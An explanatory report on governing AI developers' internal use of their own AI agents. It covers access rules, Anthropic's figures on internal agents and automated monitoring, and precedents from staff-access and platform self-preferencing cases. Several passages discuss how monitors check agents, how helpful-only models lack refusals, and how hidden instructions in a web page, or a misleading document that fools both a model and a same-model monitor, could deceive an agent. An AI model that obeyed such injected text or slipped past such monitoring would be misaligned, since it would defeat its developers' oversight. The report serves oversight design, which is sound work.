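# How AI developers' own privileged use of AI agents should be governed

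## What internal deployment is and how it differs from customer access

Companies that develop large AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, sell access to those models, and their own engineers use them to write software, run experiments and prepare the next generation of models. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own AI system for its own work, whether or not it also sells that system. Developers now give much of this work to agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a code editor, a browser or a computing cluster.

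AI developers usually use their newest models internally before customers can. An internal agent may also have permissions (the tools, data, credentials and systems it can reach) that no customer gets. Yet most rules on advanced AI were written for the release of products to outsiders. People disagree on whether internal use should meet the same access rules as customer use, a principle called parity for short. Some would leave the matter to the developer, and others want separate, stricter rules for internal agents.

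### Two definitions

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the AI testing group Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a system "available for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses nearly the same words and adds when deployment begins. It treats a tool that engineers are still building as in development, and the tool counts as deployed once it performs tasks and produces value inside the company.

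Read literally, the word "exclusively" means that a model stops being internally deployed on the day the company begins to sell it, even if staff keep using it on the same cluster with the same permissions. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. The release ended the exclusivity, but it need not have changed what OpenAI's own staff could do with the model.

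Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, reject the exclusive definition on roughly this ground. They define an internally deployed model as one that a developer uses for "privileged tasks", which "materially shape the developer's AI research, development, or operational infrastructure". They list AI research and development, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining core infrastructure. For most concerns, they argue, it makes no difference whether outsiders can also use the model, because the important things to know are how much autonomy it has inside the company and what controls surround it. They call a model unreleased if outsiders cannot access it, and they grant that such models pose an additional problem because nobody outside can easily assess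 what they are capable of or what a thief could do with them.

The task-based definition also has gaps. Kwon and Casper's examples of high-stakes internal use include a system that analyses users' behaviour to tune an engagement algorithm and a system that plans business strategy from proprietary intelligence. Neither is clearly on Charnock and colleagues' list. Charnock and colleagues answer that a model nobody outside the developer can use will very probably do privileged tasks at some point, and so will fall under the definition anyway. That seems right for the most capable general-purpose models, but it is less convincing for a model that a social media company builds only to rank posts.

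In the broad sense, internal deployment is any use a developer makes of its own system for its own work. This definition covers both groups of cases, but it also covers a press officer asking the company chatbot to shorten an email, so a rule based on it needs a further test to separate serious uses from trivial ones. The term "internal-only model" can then name the narrower case that Stix and colleagues and Kwon and Casper had in mind, a model that nobody outside the developer can use.

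### Configuration, access and application

Kwon and Casper sort the differences between internal and external use under three headings.

Configuration is how the developer has set the system up. Before a model goes on sale, the developer trains it to refuse harmful requests and usually adds filters and usage restrictions. Staff may work with versions that lack some of these safeguards. The clearest example is the helpful-only model, which hasn't been trained to refuse and complies with any request, harmful or not. Developers have ordinary reasons for keeping such versions. A tester who wants to know whether a model could help someone design a pathogen learns very little from a refusal. Kwon and Casper also describe a commercial reason: the company controls the environment and the users are its employees, so it can accept the risk of weaker safeguards in return for a more useful tool. Stix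 and colleagues identify two pressures to weaken safeguards for internal use: safeguards often reduce capability, and a company has less of its reputation at stake when only its own staff use the system.

It is much less certain how far any of this describes daily work. Kwon and Casper write that internal systems often run with reduced safeguards, but the practice they point to is the use of helpful-only models in research and development. In 2025, Stix and colleagues called their own comparison speculative because outsiders had so little insight into what happens inside AI developers. A research team's use of helpful-only models does not show that ordinary engineers' coding agents are also helpful-only. Refusals are also only one kind of safeguard. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a September 2026 news report on figures that Anthropic released, an automated monitor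 checks every action by the agents on Anthropic's most-used internal platform before it takes effect. An internal agent could therefore refuse less than a customer's agent and still be monitored more closely.

Kwon and Casper use "access" to mean how deeply a user can reach into an AI system. A customer works through a defined interface, and the developer meters and logs the traffic. An employee with the right permissions may be able to change the guidelines and tools around the model, or rewrite the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes every request and sets the model's role. Businesses that build products on a model also write system prompts, but these govern only their own products, while an insider's change can affect everyone who uses the model. Stix and colleagues mention reports, which an xAI engineer seems to have confirmed, that the system prompt of xAI's chatbot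 Grok 3 at one point included an instruction to ignore sources that mention Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation.

Insiders can also connect agents to one another. In an arrangement called orchestration, one system selects which others to use, and several may work together with little human oversight. Kwon and Casper warn that such arrangements can produce behaviour that no system would show alone. These arrangements also make it harder to say who the user is. Stix and colleagues include AI systems among the possible internal users and allow that they could be the only ones.

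Application is what the system works on. External customers mostly apply it to their own problems, while the company can apply it to the personal data of millions of people, the code that trains models, and research on the next model. Kwon and Casper quote Musk's statement that Grok would read every post and watch every video on his platform, more than 100 million a day, to match users with content. On the research side, Stix and colleagues separate three permissions an internal agent might hold: reading the company's algorithms and descriptions of its safety mechanisms, writing the code that trains a successor, and executing, which means committing that code to the company's repository or launching the training run. When they wrote, best practice was for a human engineer to review and approve what an AI system had written. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, calls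 human code review a new bottleneck and describes an automated reviewer using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, that reads every proposed change to the company's codebase before it can merge.

A developer's internal agents can have the same tools as the agents its customers use, but they run code on the systems that make and serve the model, while customers' agents run it on the customers' own systems. Mistakes therefore have consequences in different places. Kwon and Casper illustrate the gap between internal deployment and customer access by observing that an external chatbot cannot run code on the company's servers or alter its production systems. That is true, but the comparison with a chatbot exaggerates the difference, because customers now buy agents that run code too.

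### The four parts of access rules

Any access rules must specify who may use the model, which safeguards stay on, what the agent may access, and what the developer records and reports. Kwon and Casper's three headings divide the subject differently. For instance, their configuration heading covers both the ability to launch training runs and helpful-only models, although what an agent can access is unrelated to its willingness to answer a dangerous question.

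Keeping the parts separate is useful because a developer can loosen one while tightening another. Suppose a tester has a helpful-only model on an isolated machine with no network connection, and an engineer has the ordinary model, which still refuses some requests, with permission to change the code that trains its successor. Both have privileged access, in the sense of permissions or settings that outside users do not get. A rule that refusals must stay on would stop the tester's work without affecting the engineer's agent, while a rule against changing training code without human approval would restrict only the engineer's agent.

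Anthropic describes a case in which a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a short text description and access to the cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, tested one environment setting at a time, found the debugging flag that caused the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with the two to three days that Anthropic says is normal. A customer could use the same model to investigate crashing jobs in their own data centre. The table compares the two uses in general terms. The right-hand column describes what an internal research agent can have, and practice will differ between companies.

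| | Through a customer's account | As an internal research agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Who may use it:** user identity | An outsider who has accepted the terms; the developer may know little more than the account details | A known employee or team, or another agent working for them |
| **Safeguards:** refusals | Refusal training and filters, which the customer cannot remove | The customer's version or, for some research and testing, a helpful-only version |
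| **Reach:** tools | Tools that the customer connects, acting on the customer's systems | The developer's code repository and clusters, the launching of training runs, other internal agents |
| **Reach:** data | The customer's own files and requests | Possibly proprietary code, training data, unreleased results and users' personal data |
| **Records:** logging | The developer logs traffic through its interface | The developer decides; Anthropic monitors every action on its main internal platform |
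| **Reports:** who outside learns of it | Users, researchers, journalists and competitors can all observe the model's behaviour | Mainly what the developer discloses, plus confidential summaries to regulators under some laws |

The last row differs in kind from the others because someone outside the company can see when a customer's agent misbehaves, while the same fault in an internal agent may have no outside witness. Charnock and colleagues point out that developers have no standard procedure for reporting on the models they use internally. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, does require large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But Kwon and Casper find gaps in how this and similar laws define their scope, keep up with changing systems and get information to regulators.

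### How much internal use there is

Anthropic has published three figures that give an idea of scale.

The oldest of them concerns code. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This figure counts lines that reached production, while the 90% or more that Anthropic's leaders have cited publicly includes scripts and experimental code. The company regards 80% as conservative because its method of tracing lines to Claude misses some, and because part of the remainder is auto-generated rather than written by people. Still, the share of lines Claude writes doesn't measure its share of the work. Similarly, Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

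With its September figures, Anthropic tried to measure the work itself. Mint reported that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means AL4 on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. In August, more than 90% of the measured work was at AL3 or above. Anthropic found no area at AL5, so roughly two thirds of the total was at AL3.

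In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. This figure excludes agents on other platforms. The online monitor analysed more than a billion of these agents' decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. A second system reviews activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 a week reach a human reviewer.

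All of these numbers come from the company they describe. Anthropic compiled the 26% figure from its own work records, including Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company concedes that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-produced work carries a risk. More broadly, *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost wholly dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

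METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since examined Anthropic's internal data. It worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to training information, results for unreleased models and interviews with staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives METR's main estimate, that Anthropic was making about two years' worth of progress in one, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and development. It also found that Anthropic's researchers use the models mainly as assistants rather than replacements, which is consistent with most work being at AL3.

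This is better evidence than a company blog post, but METR asked how fast the models improve, which does not confirm how many agents are running or what share of the work they lead. Readers also cannot fully check METR's answer, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

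## How software companies learned to limit their own staff's access

Software companies had to manage privileged access long before they had AI agents. Support staff must open customers' accounts to fix them, and engineers must change the systems that hold everyone's data. The same permissions let an employee, or a thief with the employee's password, read a stranger's private messages. Companies narrowed these permissions slowly, usually after a public failure and sometimes under a regulator's order.

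### Least privilege

The companies eventually adopted least privilege, a principle much older than they are. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) held that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". In its airline example, a reservation agent can book and cancel seats for passengers he can name but cannot print the full passenger list, so police who want the list have to ask a manager. Such limits reduce the damage from an accident or error. They also make misuse easier to investigate, because fewer programs could have been responsible.

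Saltzer and Schroeder also argued that access should be off by default, so that somebody has to justify granting it. Another of their principles is that a lock that needs two keys, held by different people, is safer than a lock with one, because deceiving or corrupting a single keyholder won't open it. They also warned that the intruder may be "an otherwise legitimate user" of the system.

### Twitter's administrators

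The US consumer protection regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), alleged in its *Complaint* (2010) that from July 2006 to July 2009 almost every Twitter employee could reset a user's password, read private messages and send tweets in the user's name. Until January 2009, staff logged in with their administrative passwords on the same public web page as ordinary users.

That month an intruder ran a password-guessing program against the page. After thousands of attempts, it found an employee's password, a common dictionary word in lower-case letters. The intruder reset users' passwords and posted some of them on a website, and other people used them to send false tweets from nine accounts. One of these tweets, from Barack Obama's account, offered his more than 150,000 followers a chance to win $500 of petrol. In April a second intruder broke into an employee's personal email, found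 two old passwords and used them to work out the administrative password.

The FTC charged Twitter with deception. Twitter had told users that only the author and recipient could view a direct message, but the commission argued that the company's security did not support such promises. It said Twitter had failed, among other things, to restrict each person's access "according to the needs of that person's job", which is the principle of least privilege. The settlement, finalised in 2011, barred Twitter for 20 years from misleading consumers about its security. It also required the company to set up a security programme and have an independent auditor assess the programme every other year for 10 years.

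### Uber's "God View" and Ring's videos

In November 2014 journalists reported that Uber had an internal tracking tool called "God View" that displayed riders' personal information. They also reported that an executive had suggested hiring researchers to look into the private lives of journalists who criticised the company. Uber responded publicly that its policy barred all employees from looking up riders or drivers without a legitimate business purpose, and that security specialists monitored access on an ongoing basis.

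The FTC alleged in its revised *Complaint* of 2018 that much of this monitoring did not take place. Uber built an automated system in December 2014, but did not design or staff it to review thousands of workers continuously. It stopped using the system about eight months later and started on a replacement. From August 2015 to May 2016, it was slow to follow up on alerts. For roughly the first six of those months, it monitored access only to the accounts of prominent insiders, such as executives. For all other accounts, it relied on employees to report one another.

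Uber's handling of programs is closer still to the case of AI agents. Until about September 2014, Uber let all its engineers and programs use a single access key that gave full administrative control over everything in its cloud storage. One engineer posted the key publicly on GitHub, a site where developers share code. In May 2014 an intruder used the key to open a file containing more than 100,000 drivers' names and licence numbers. In 2016 intruders found another key in Uber's private code and took about 25.6 million names and email addresses.

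The FTC announced a first settlement with Uber in August 2017. Uber had known about the second breach since November 2016 and had concealed it from the commission, which was then investigating the first. The company had also paid the intruders $100,000 through a programme meant to reward people who report security flaws. The FTC therefore expanded the settlement in 2018. Under the revised *Decision and Order*, Uber may not misstate how far it monitors internal access, and it must run a privacy programme that covers how it manages access keys, among other things. An independent assessor approved by the FTC must examine the programme every two years for 20 years. Staff who regularly access personal information must sign to confirm that they have received the order. Uber neither admitted nor denied the allegations. *Statement of Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter* (2018) supports the order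 but argues that the FTC needed more authority and further remedies.

Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, had a simpler version of the same problem. In a 2023 complaint, the FTC alleged that Ring had let every employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine watch any customer's videos, whether or not their work required it. One employee viewed thousands of recordings from women's cameras in places such as bedrooms and bathrooms, and stopped only after a colleague noticed. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million, delete data products built from videos its staff had unlawfully viewed, and adopt a privacy and security programme with limits on human review.

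### Twitter again, in 2020 and 2022

Twitter said that by 2020 it had restricted its support tools to staff with a valid business reason to use them. Attackers still managed to take over accounts on 15 July 2020. They telephoned employees and claimed to work in Twitter's IT department, according to Alicyn Cooley's summary of the official investigation. Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020) reports that some of the first employees they deceived had no permission to manage accounts, but that the attackers used those employees' credentials to learn how the company worked internally and then went after colleagues who did have permission. They targeted 130 accounts, tweeted from 45 and opened the private messages of 36.

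Limiting permissions by job evidently made the attack harder, since the attackers needed a second round of victims, but it could not help once they had the right person's credentials. Twitter responded by sharply cutting internal access, and warned users that it would be slower to answer support requests and reports of abusive tweets. The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated and found that the hack took roughly 24 hours, according to the National Law Review. *New York DFS Calls for Regulation of Social Media Platforms* (2020), by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, describes the department's proposal that large social media companies be designated "systemically important" and regulated accordingly.

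Peiter Zatko, Twitter's head of security until it dismissed him, then gave a much less reassuring account of its controls. In 2022 his lawyers sent a complaint, Whistleblower Aid's *Protected Disclosures of Federal Trade Commission Act*, to the FTC and two other federal bodies. He was concerned about access to the "production environment", the live systems that run the service and hold users' data. CNN (2022) reported that he had tried to restrict engineers' access after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, because he feared that an employee who sympathised with the rioters might manipulate the platform.

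Zatko (2022) told the Senate in written answers, *Questions for the Record*, that every Twitter engineer received access to the live service on joining. Several engineers had told him that anyone with this access could work out how to tweet as any user. Twitter had no proper test environment, so engineers tried out changes on the live service. If an employee looked up user data improperly, Twitter generally could not tell, because it kept too few logs or did not monitor the ones it had. *Twitter Whistleblower* (2022), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, puts the number of people with such access at over 4,000 engineers, while KTVZ's *Twitter is unable to catch and remove foreign agents in its ranks* gives about half of some 7,000 employees.

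Twitter had dismissed Zatko and was in dispute with him, and some of what he reported came from colleagues. But Twitter's reply, as reported by ABC17 News, did not refute his main point. The company said it kept laptops with outdated software off its live systems and required code to meet review and record-keeping requirements before it changed the live product. Neither measure stops an engineer with an up-to-date laptop from reading users' data.

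Twitter had been under the FTC's 2011 order throughout. Zatko's explanation is that the FTC accepted the company's own descriptions. He wrote that when asked about a technical weakness, Twitter would present one narrow example of a fix as though it were typical. He recommended that the FTC demand verifiable data and use auditors whom the company does not pay. The FTC's *Decision* reopening the order records that the US government took Twitter back to court over it in May 2022. Twitter agreed to pay $150 million, but the case concerned the use of security contact details for advertising, not staff access.

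### The standard controls

The FTC mostly required "reasonable" controls and let companies design them. The controls below are now ordinary practice in security engineering, and each addresses a weakness in at least one of these cases.

Role-based permissions apply least privilege to jobs. The company lists each job's tasks and grants only the permissions those tasks need. A new employee starts with no permissions and receives the set for her job. When she moves to another team, the company removes the old set before adding the new one. Under such a system, Twitter's early accountants or recruiters could not have reset a user's password.

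Time-limited access is meant for permissions that someone needs only occasionally. An engineer requests access to a particular database for, say, two hours and gives a reason, and the access ends automatically when the time is up. An access key that expires in hours is also of little use to a thief who finds it months later in a code repository.

The most sensitive actions require a second person's approval. The engineer describes the intended change, the system sends the request to someone else with the authority to judge it, and the change goes ahead only if that person agrees, as with Saltzer and Schroeder's two-key lock. At Twitter in 2020, such a rule might have prevented the attackers from resetting a celebrity's password with one employee's credentials, although they had already deceived several employees and could have tried to deceive another.

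Waiting for approval is dangerous when a service fails overnight, so companies also provide emergency access, often called "break-glass" access. The engineer on duty takes broad permissions at once and records why. The system alerts others immediately, and the permissions expire when the emergency ends. A colleague then reviews everything the engineer did. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (2012) gives the similar example of a shop's emergency exit, which insiders may use only in an emergency.

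All of this depends on records. Twitter, according to Zatko, recorded too little to find misuse. The system should write each use of a permission to a separate log, where the people it records can add entries but cannot change or delete them. Saltzer and Schroeder were sceptical of relying on records alone, because a clever attacker can erase them. Somebody also has to read the log and follow up what it shows. For a time, Uber did not promptly follow up its alerts.

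### How well the controls fit AI agents

Least privilege applies to AI agents as well, since Saltzer and Schroeder wrote it for programs as well as people. So do blocking access by default and keeping logs outside an agent's reach. Some of this is easier with agents than with employees. A company can create a new set of permissions for every task, which would be too much work with human staff, and can withdraw them without a personnel dispute. Limits on access also help when somebody deceives the agent, for example with instructions hidden in a web page it reads, much as they slowed the callers who deceived Twitter's staff.

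It can be hard to know what access a job needs. Research is often less predictable than a support worker's tasks. When Claude traced the cause of the crashing training jobs at Anthropic, nobody could have listed the relevant settings in advance. A reasonable compromise would be to let an agent read widely, test changes on a single copy and ask before applying a fix to every job. This limits what the agent can break, but does little to prevent it from learning or leaking sensitive information.

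Other controls were designed for people who can be punished. Uber warned employees that snooping could lead to dismissal and legal action, and the FTC required staff to sign to confirm they had received its order. Emergency access relies heavily on this kind of deterrent, because the engineer can do almost anything for an hour but knows that a colleague will review those actions afterward. An agent has no job or savings to lose. After a bad review, its developer can take away its permissions or retrain it, and retraining, unlike dismissal, can correct every copy at once. But the prospect of review probably doesn't restrain an agent beforehand as it does an employee. More of the protection therefore has to come from blocking agents' actions before they happen, and a person should remain answerable for what each agent was asked to do.

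An agent's speed weakens controls that depend on human attention. Saltzer and Schroeder made a similar point about passwords. There are 456,976 possible four-letter passwords, which may be enough against someone typing guesses at a terminal but not against a machine that tries a million a second. An agent can do far more than an engineer in two hours of access, so limiting the number or size of its actions may be more useful than limiting its time. A second person cannot approve every action either. The load on Anthropic's monitor in August 2026 works out at over 370 agent decisions a second. People can approve only a small selection, such as launching a large training run or deleting data, and software has to check the rest.

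If that software is another copy of the same model, the second key may add little protection. A two-key lock works because each keyholder has to be deceived separately. Two copies are likely to share weaknesses, so a misleading document that persuades one could persuade the other. A different model, or a simple program that enforces fixed limits, would come closer to what Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind.

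Role-based permissions and logs also assume that one account belongs to one person. Saltzer and Schroeder call the holder of permissions a "principal" and treat it as the entity accountable for their use. But an engineer may run dozens of agents at once, and some of those may start others. If they all use the engineer's credentials, each gets all her permissions, including those its task doesn't need, and the log records all their actions as hers. Uber's shared key caused similar problems with far simpler programs. Each running agent should instead have its own identity, tied to the person who started it, and permissions that end when its task does. An agent that starts another should be able to pass on only permissions it already holds, and the log should record the whole chain back to a person.

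## How platform owners exempted their own products from rules for others

Least privilege limits what a company's staff can do to its users. Companies that run platforms, such as operating systems, marketplaces and telephone networks, compete with businesses that depend on those platforms. They can also privilege their own products by giving them interfaces, data or priority that they refuse to everyone else. Regulators have often responded by ordering some form of parity. Their cases show how companies argue against such a rule, comply with it and evade it.

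### Microsoft's undocumented interfaces

Programs use application programming interfaces (APIs) to get services from an operating system, such as opening a file or drawing a window. Outside programmers can use an API properly only if they know that it exists and how it behaves. Microsoft made both Windows and many of the programs that ran on it, so its programmers could know more about Windows than its rivals did.

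The US government sued Microsoft in 1998 over its Windows monopoly and later settled. The *Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2002) required Microsoft to disclose the APIs that its own middleware used to interact with Windows. Middleware is software, such as a web browser or media player, that sits between the operating system and other programs. For each new major version of its middleware, Microsoft had to disclose the APIs by the last major test release so that rivals could prepare before launch. The U.S. Department of Justice said the purpose was to ensure that competing middleware and server software could work with Windows.

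This rule covered any interface that Microsoft's own middleware used, so nobody had to draw up a list of important interfaces. Its weakness was that it left out interfaces used only by Microsoft's Office programs, which did not count as middleware.

The judgment also included exceptions for security. Microsoft could withhold details, such as keys, that would compromise particular anti-piracy, anti-virus or encryption systems. Before licensing security-related interfaces, it could require that the applicant had no history of software counterfeiting, had a reasonable business need, ran a genuine business and would pay for a third party to test its program. These conditions let Microsoft refuse untrustworthy applicants without letting it refuse everyone on security grounds.

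The European case concerned work group servers, the machines through which an office shares files and printers and manages its users' accounts. Sun Microsystems wanted its server software to work with Windows PCs as smoothly as Microsoft's did. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 May 2004* (2007), which summarises a ruling from March 2004, found that Microsoft had abused its dominance by refusing Sun the necessary information. Sun needed the specifications of the protocols, the rules by which the machines exchange messages, but not the Windows source code. Microsoft had given the industry similar information about earlier versions. It held more than 90% of the market for PC operating systems and, on most measures, 60% to 75% of the market for work group servers. Customers said they valued security and reliability in a server, but the Commission found that Microsoft's privileged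 connection to Windows had made those qualities secondary.

Microsoft's main defence was that disclosure would amount to licensing its intellectual property. In testimony for the American case, it had also argued that the wider disclosure some states wanted would promote cloning of Windows features rather than interoperability. The Commission replied that specifications would not let anyone clone the product and that the industry commonly disclosed such information. Microsoft also claimed to have no economic incentive to shut rivals out, but the Commission found that internal documents from Microsoft executives contradicted this.

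The EU's Court of First Instance (2007) upheld this part of the decision. It accepted that even dominant companies may normally choose their business partners. But refusing to license intellectual property is an abuse if rivals in a neighbouring market cannot do without it, the refusal would exclude effective competition there and prevent a new product that customers want, and the owner has no objective justification. The court agreed that rivals' servers had to work with Windows networks "on an equal footing" with Microsoft's to be viable. The head of antitrust at the US Department of Justice objected that the ruling would harm consumers by "chilling innovation", as EDRi's *EU court confirms the 497 million euro fine against Microsoft* (2007) records.

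Formal access to the documentation was not enough, because Microsoft could still set the price. EUbusiness (2008) reported that the Commission imposed a further penalty of €899 million in February 2008 because Microsoft had charged unreasonable prices for the documentation until October 2007. By then, more than nine years had passed since the refusal began. The EU's General Court later reduced the penalty to €860 million.

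The two cases also differed in how far outsiders could inspect Microsoft. The American judgment let government representatives examine source code, interview employees and demand written reports under oath. It also set up a committee of three software experts who had not recently worked for Microsoft or its competitors. The European Commission tried to appoint a monitoring trustee with independent access to Microsoft's staff, premises and source code, at Microsoft's expense. The Court of First Instance annulled this measure because no EU law authorized the Commission to give such powers to a third party.

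### Facebook's exemptions for partners and celebrities

Facebook used to let outside apps read data about a user's friends as well as about the user. It announced in 2014 that it would end access to friends' data, and did so in 2015. In December 2018 a UK parliamentary committee published internal Facebook emails obtained from Six4Three, an app developer that was suing Facebook over the change. According to PBS, the committee concluded that Facebook had "whitelisted" companies such as Airbnb and Netflix, letting them keep access, and that it was unclear whether users had consented or how Facebook had chosen the companies.

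The emails show that exemptions were routine. In November 2013, before the change, Facebook staff were managing 5,200 whitelisted apps. Facebook had a standard contract for non-public APIs, but staff discussing an exemption for the Royal Bank of Canada found that the bank had not signed one. They also asked how much the bank was spending on advertising. Another email included a proposal to tell apps that they must spend $250,000 a year on advertising to keep their access to data. In 2013, on the day Twitter launched its video app Vine, Mark Zuckerberg approved cutting off Vine's access to friends' data.

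Facebook answered that the emails were incomplete and misleading without context. Zuckerberg said the 2014 change was meant to stop abusive apps, like the quiz app whose data had gone to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Six4Three was Facebook's opponent in litigation, so its selection of documents deserves some caution. Facebook's explanation may be true of the general rule, but it does not justify the exceptions. A company could reasonably trust Netflix more than an unknown quiz-maker, but advertising spending would be a poor measure of that trust.

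Facebook's cross-check programme exempted some users from immediate enforcement of its content rules. According to Tech Policy Press' *Examining Meta's Cross-Check Program*, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the programme shielded millions of people, based on documents from the whistleblower Frances Haugen. Outsiders already knew that such a programme existed, but its scale shocked them. Facebook usually removed an ordinary user's post at once if it seemed to break the rules, but left up the same post from a user on a cross-check list until people had reviewed it further.

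The company, now called Meta, defended this as a matter of quality. Its *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021) presented cross-check as a guard against removing posts by mistake. Such mistakes are a real problem. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, noted that Meta attempted about 100 million enforcement actions a day, so even 99% accuracy would mean a million mistakes daily.

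The board nonetheless found that Meta had chosen whom to protect largely for business reasons. Reviews took more than five days on average, and offending posts stayed up during that time, when they could do the most harm. Meta also gave the board no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones, although accuracy was its stated reason for the programme.

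The board's 32 recommendations in December 2022 allowed Meta to keep treating some users differently. The board asked Meta to give journalists and human rights groups priority over business partners, publish the criteria for its lists, and hide content suspected of the most serious violations during review. Meta agreed to separate business interests from human rights where possible. It refused to let users apply for protection, saying bad actors would exploit the system, and gave a similar reason for not publishing all its detailed criteria. It also declined to require two employees for every addition to the lists, saying this would divert staff from urgent cases.

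Meta said throughout that the same Community Standards applied to everyone. This was true of the written rules, but cross-check changed when and how Meta enforced them. Meta would therefore have complied with a parity rule that compared only the written rules.

### Amazon's use of sellers' data

Amazon runs a marketplace for independent sellers and competes with them as a retailer. To run the marketplace, it has to know what each seller sells, in what quantity and at what price. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2022) reports a preliminary finding that Amazon used sellers' non-public data to calibrate its own retail decisions. The Commission also reached the preliminary conclusion that the criteria for Amazon's Prime programme and its Buy Box, the prominent offer on a product page, unduly favoured Amazon's own retail business and the sellers that used its delivery service.

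Jeff Bezos told the US Congress in 2020 that Amazon's policy forbade using data on individual sellers to help its own-brand products, but that he could not guarantee nobody had ever broken it. Uber's policy against looking up riders had the same limitation.

In December 2022 the European Commission made a set of promises by Amazon legally binding. The decision, *Case AT.40462* (2022), rests on Article 9 of the EU's antitrust regulation, which allows this without a finding that the company broke the law. Amazon promised not to use non-public seller data for its retail business. According to RTTNews' *EC Accepts Amazon's Commitments On E-Commerce Marketplace* (2022), the promise covers algorithmic tools as well as employees. This matters because software that sets prices or chooses stock can use a rival's data to Amazon's benefit without any employee seeing it.

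In July 2022, the European Commission (2022) described Amazon's offer as lasting five years, with a monitoring trustee reporting regularly to the Commission. The final version kept the five-year term for seller data and extended some of the Prime and Buy Box promises to seven years. The seller-data promise will therefore end around the close of 2027, but a permanent law, the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), now covers much of the same conduct. The DMA sets rules for "gatekeepers", very large platforms that other businesses need to reach customers, and forbids them to use business users' non-public data to compete with those users. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.9.2023 designating Amazon as a gatekeeper* (2023) brought Amazon under the act. The consumer organisation BEUC welcomed the act's ban on "self-preferencing", the practice of favouring one's own products, in *Commission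 antitrust decision obliges Amazon to give consumers more choice* (2022).

### Apple's private interfaces and tracking prompt

Article 6(7) of the DMA applies the idea behind the Microsoft cases to phones. A gatekeeper must give other companies free and effective access to the same operating system features that its own devices and services use. This matters for products such as smartwatches, because an Apple Watch could exchange information with an iPhone in ways that a competitor's watch could not.

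In March 2025 the Commission adopted two decisions that specified what Apple had to do. One covers nine features for connected devices, including the display of iPhone notifications on a watch, automatic Wi-Fi connection and easier pairing. The other governs how Apple handles developers' requests for access, including deadlines and the information Apple must provide. Apple challenged the decisions in the EU's General Court later that year.

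Apple defends itself on grounds of security and privacy. Notifications can contain private messages, and a list of the Wi-Fi networks a phone has joined can reveal where its owner has been. Apple argues that it would have to pass such information to companies that may handle it less carefully. The objection has some merit, because Apple's own watch can receive a message without any other company seeing it. The DMA therefore lets a gatekeeper take measures to protect the integrity of its system, provided that they are strictly necessary and proportionate and that it justifies them. The American Microsoft judgment likewise let Microsoft limit the risk from access if it explained each limit.

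Apple can also avoid sharing a feature by not offering it. In 2024 it announced that, because of the DMA, it would not offer EU users iPhone Mirroring, which lets people control their phone from a Mac. European customers went without the feature, but Apple also gained no advantage over rivals from it there.

A French case tested privacy as a defence more directly. Since April 2021 Apple has required apps to show a prompt asking permission before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites. In March 2025 France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million over how it applied this requirement between April 2021 and July 2023. The authority objected that Apple's prompt did not satisfy French privacy law by itself, so other publishers usually had to ask for consent again in a second window. Users then had to agree to tracking twice, although a single refusal was enough to block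 it. The authority did not object to the aim of protecting privacy. For its own data collection, Apple at first sought no equivalent consent and later used a single window. Apple replied that its prompt applied equally to all developers, including itself. That was true of tracking as Apple defined it, but the definition left out much of what Apple did with data from its own services. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority fined Apple about €98 million over the same prompt.

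### Two rules that bound the owner's own teams

Around 2002, Amazon barred its teams from using private routes into one another's systems. The best-known account comes from Steve Yegge, a former Amazon engineer, in a 2011 post that he meant for his colleagues at Google but accidentally made public. As he remembered it, Jeff Bezos ordered every team to expose its data and functions through service interfaces. Teams could communicate only through these interfaces, so one team could not read another's database directly or use a back door. They also had to design every interface so that Amazon could later open it to outside developers. Anyone who disobeyed would be fired.

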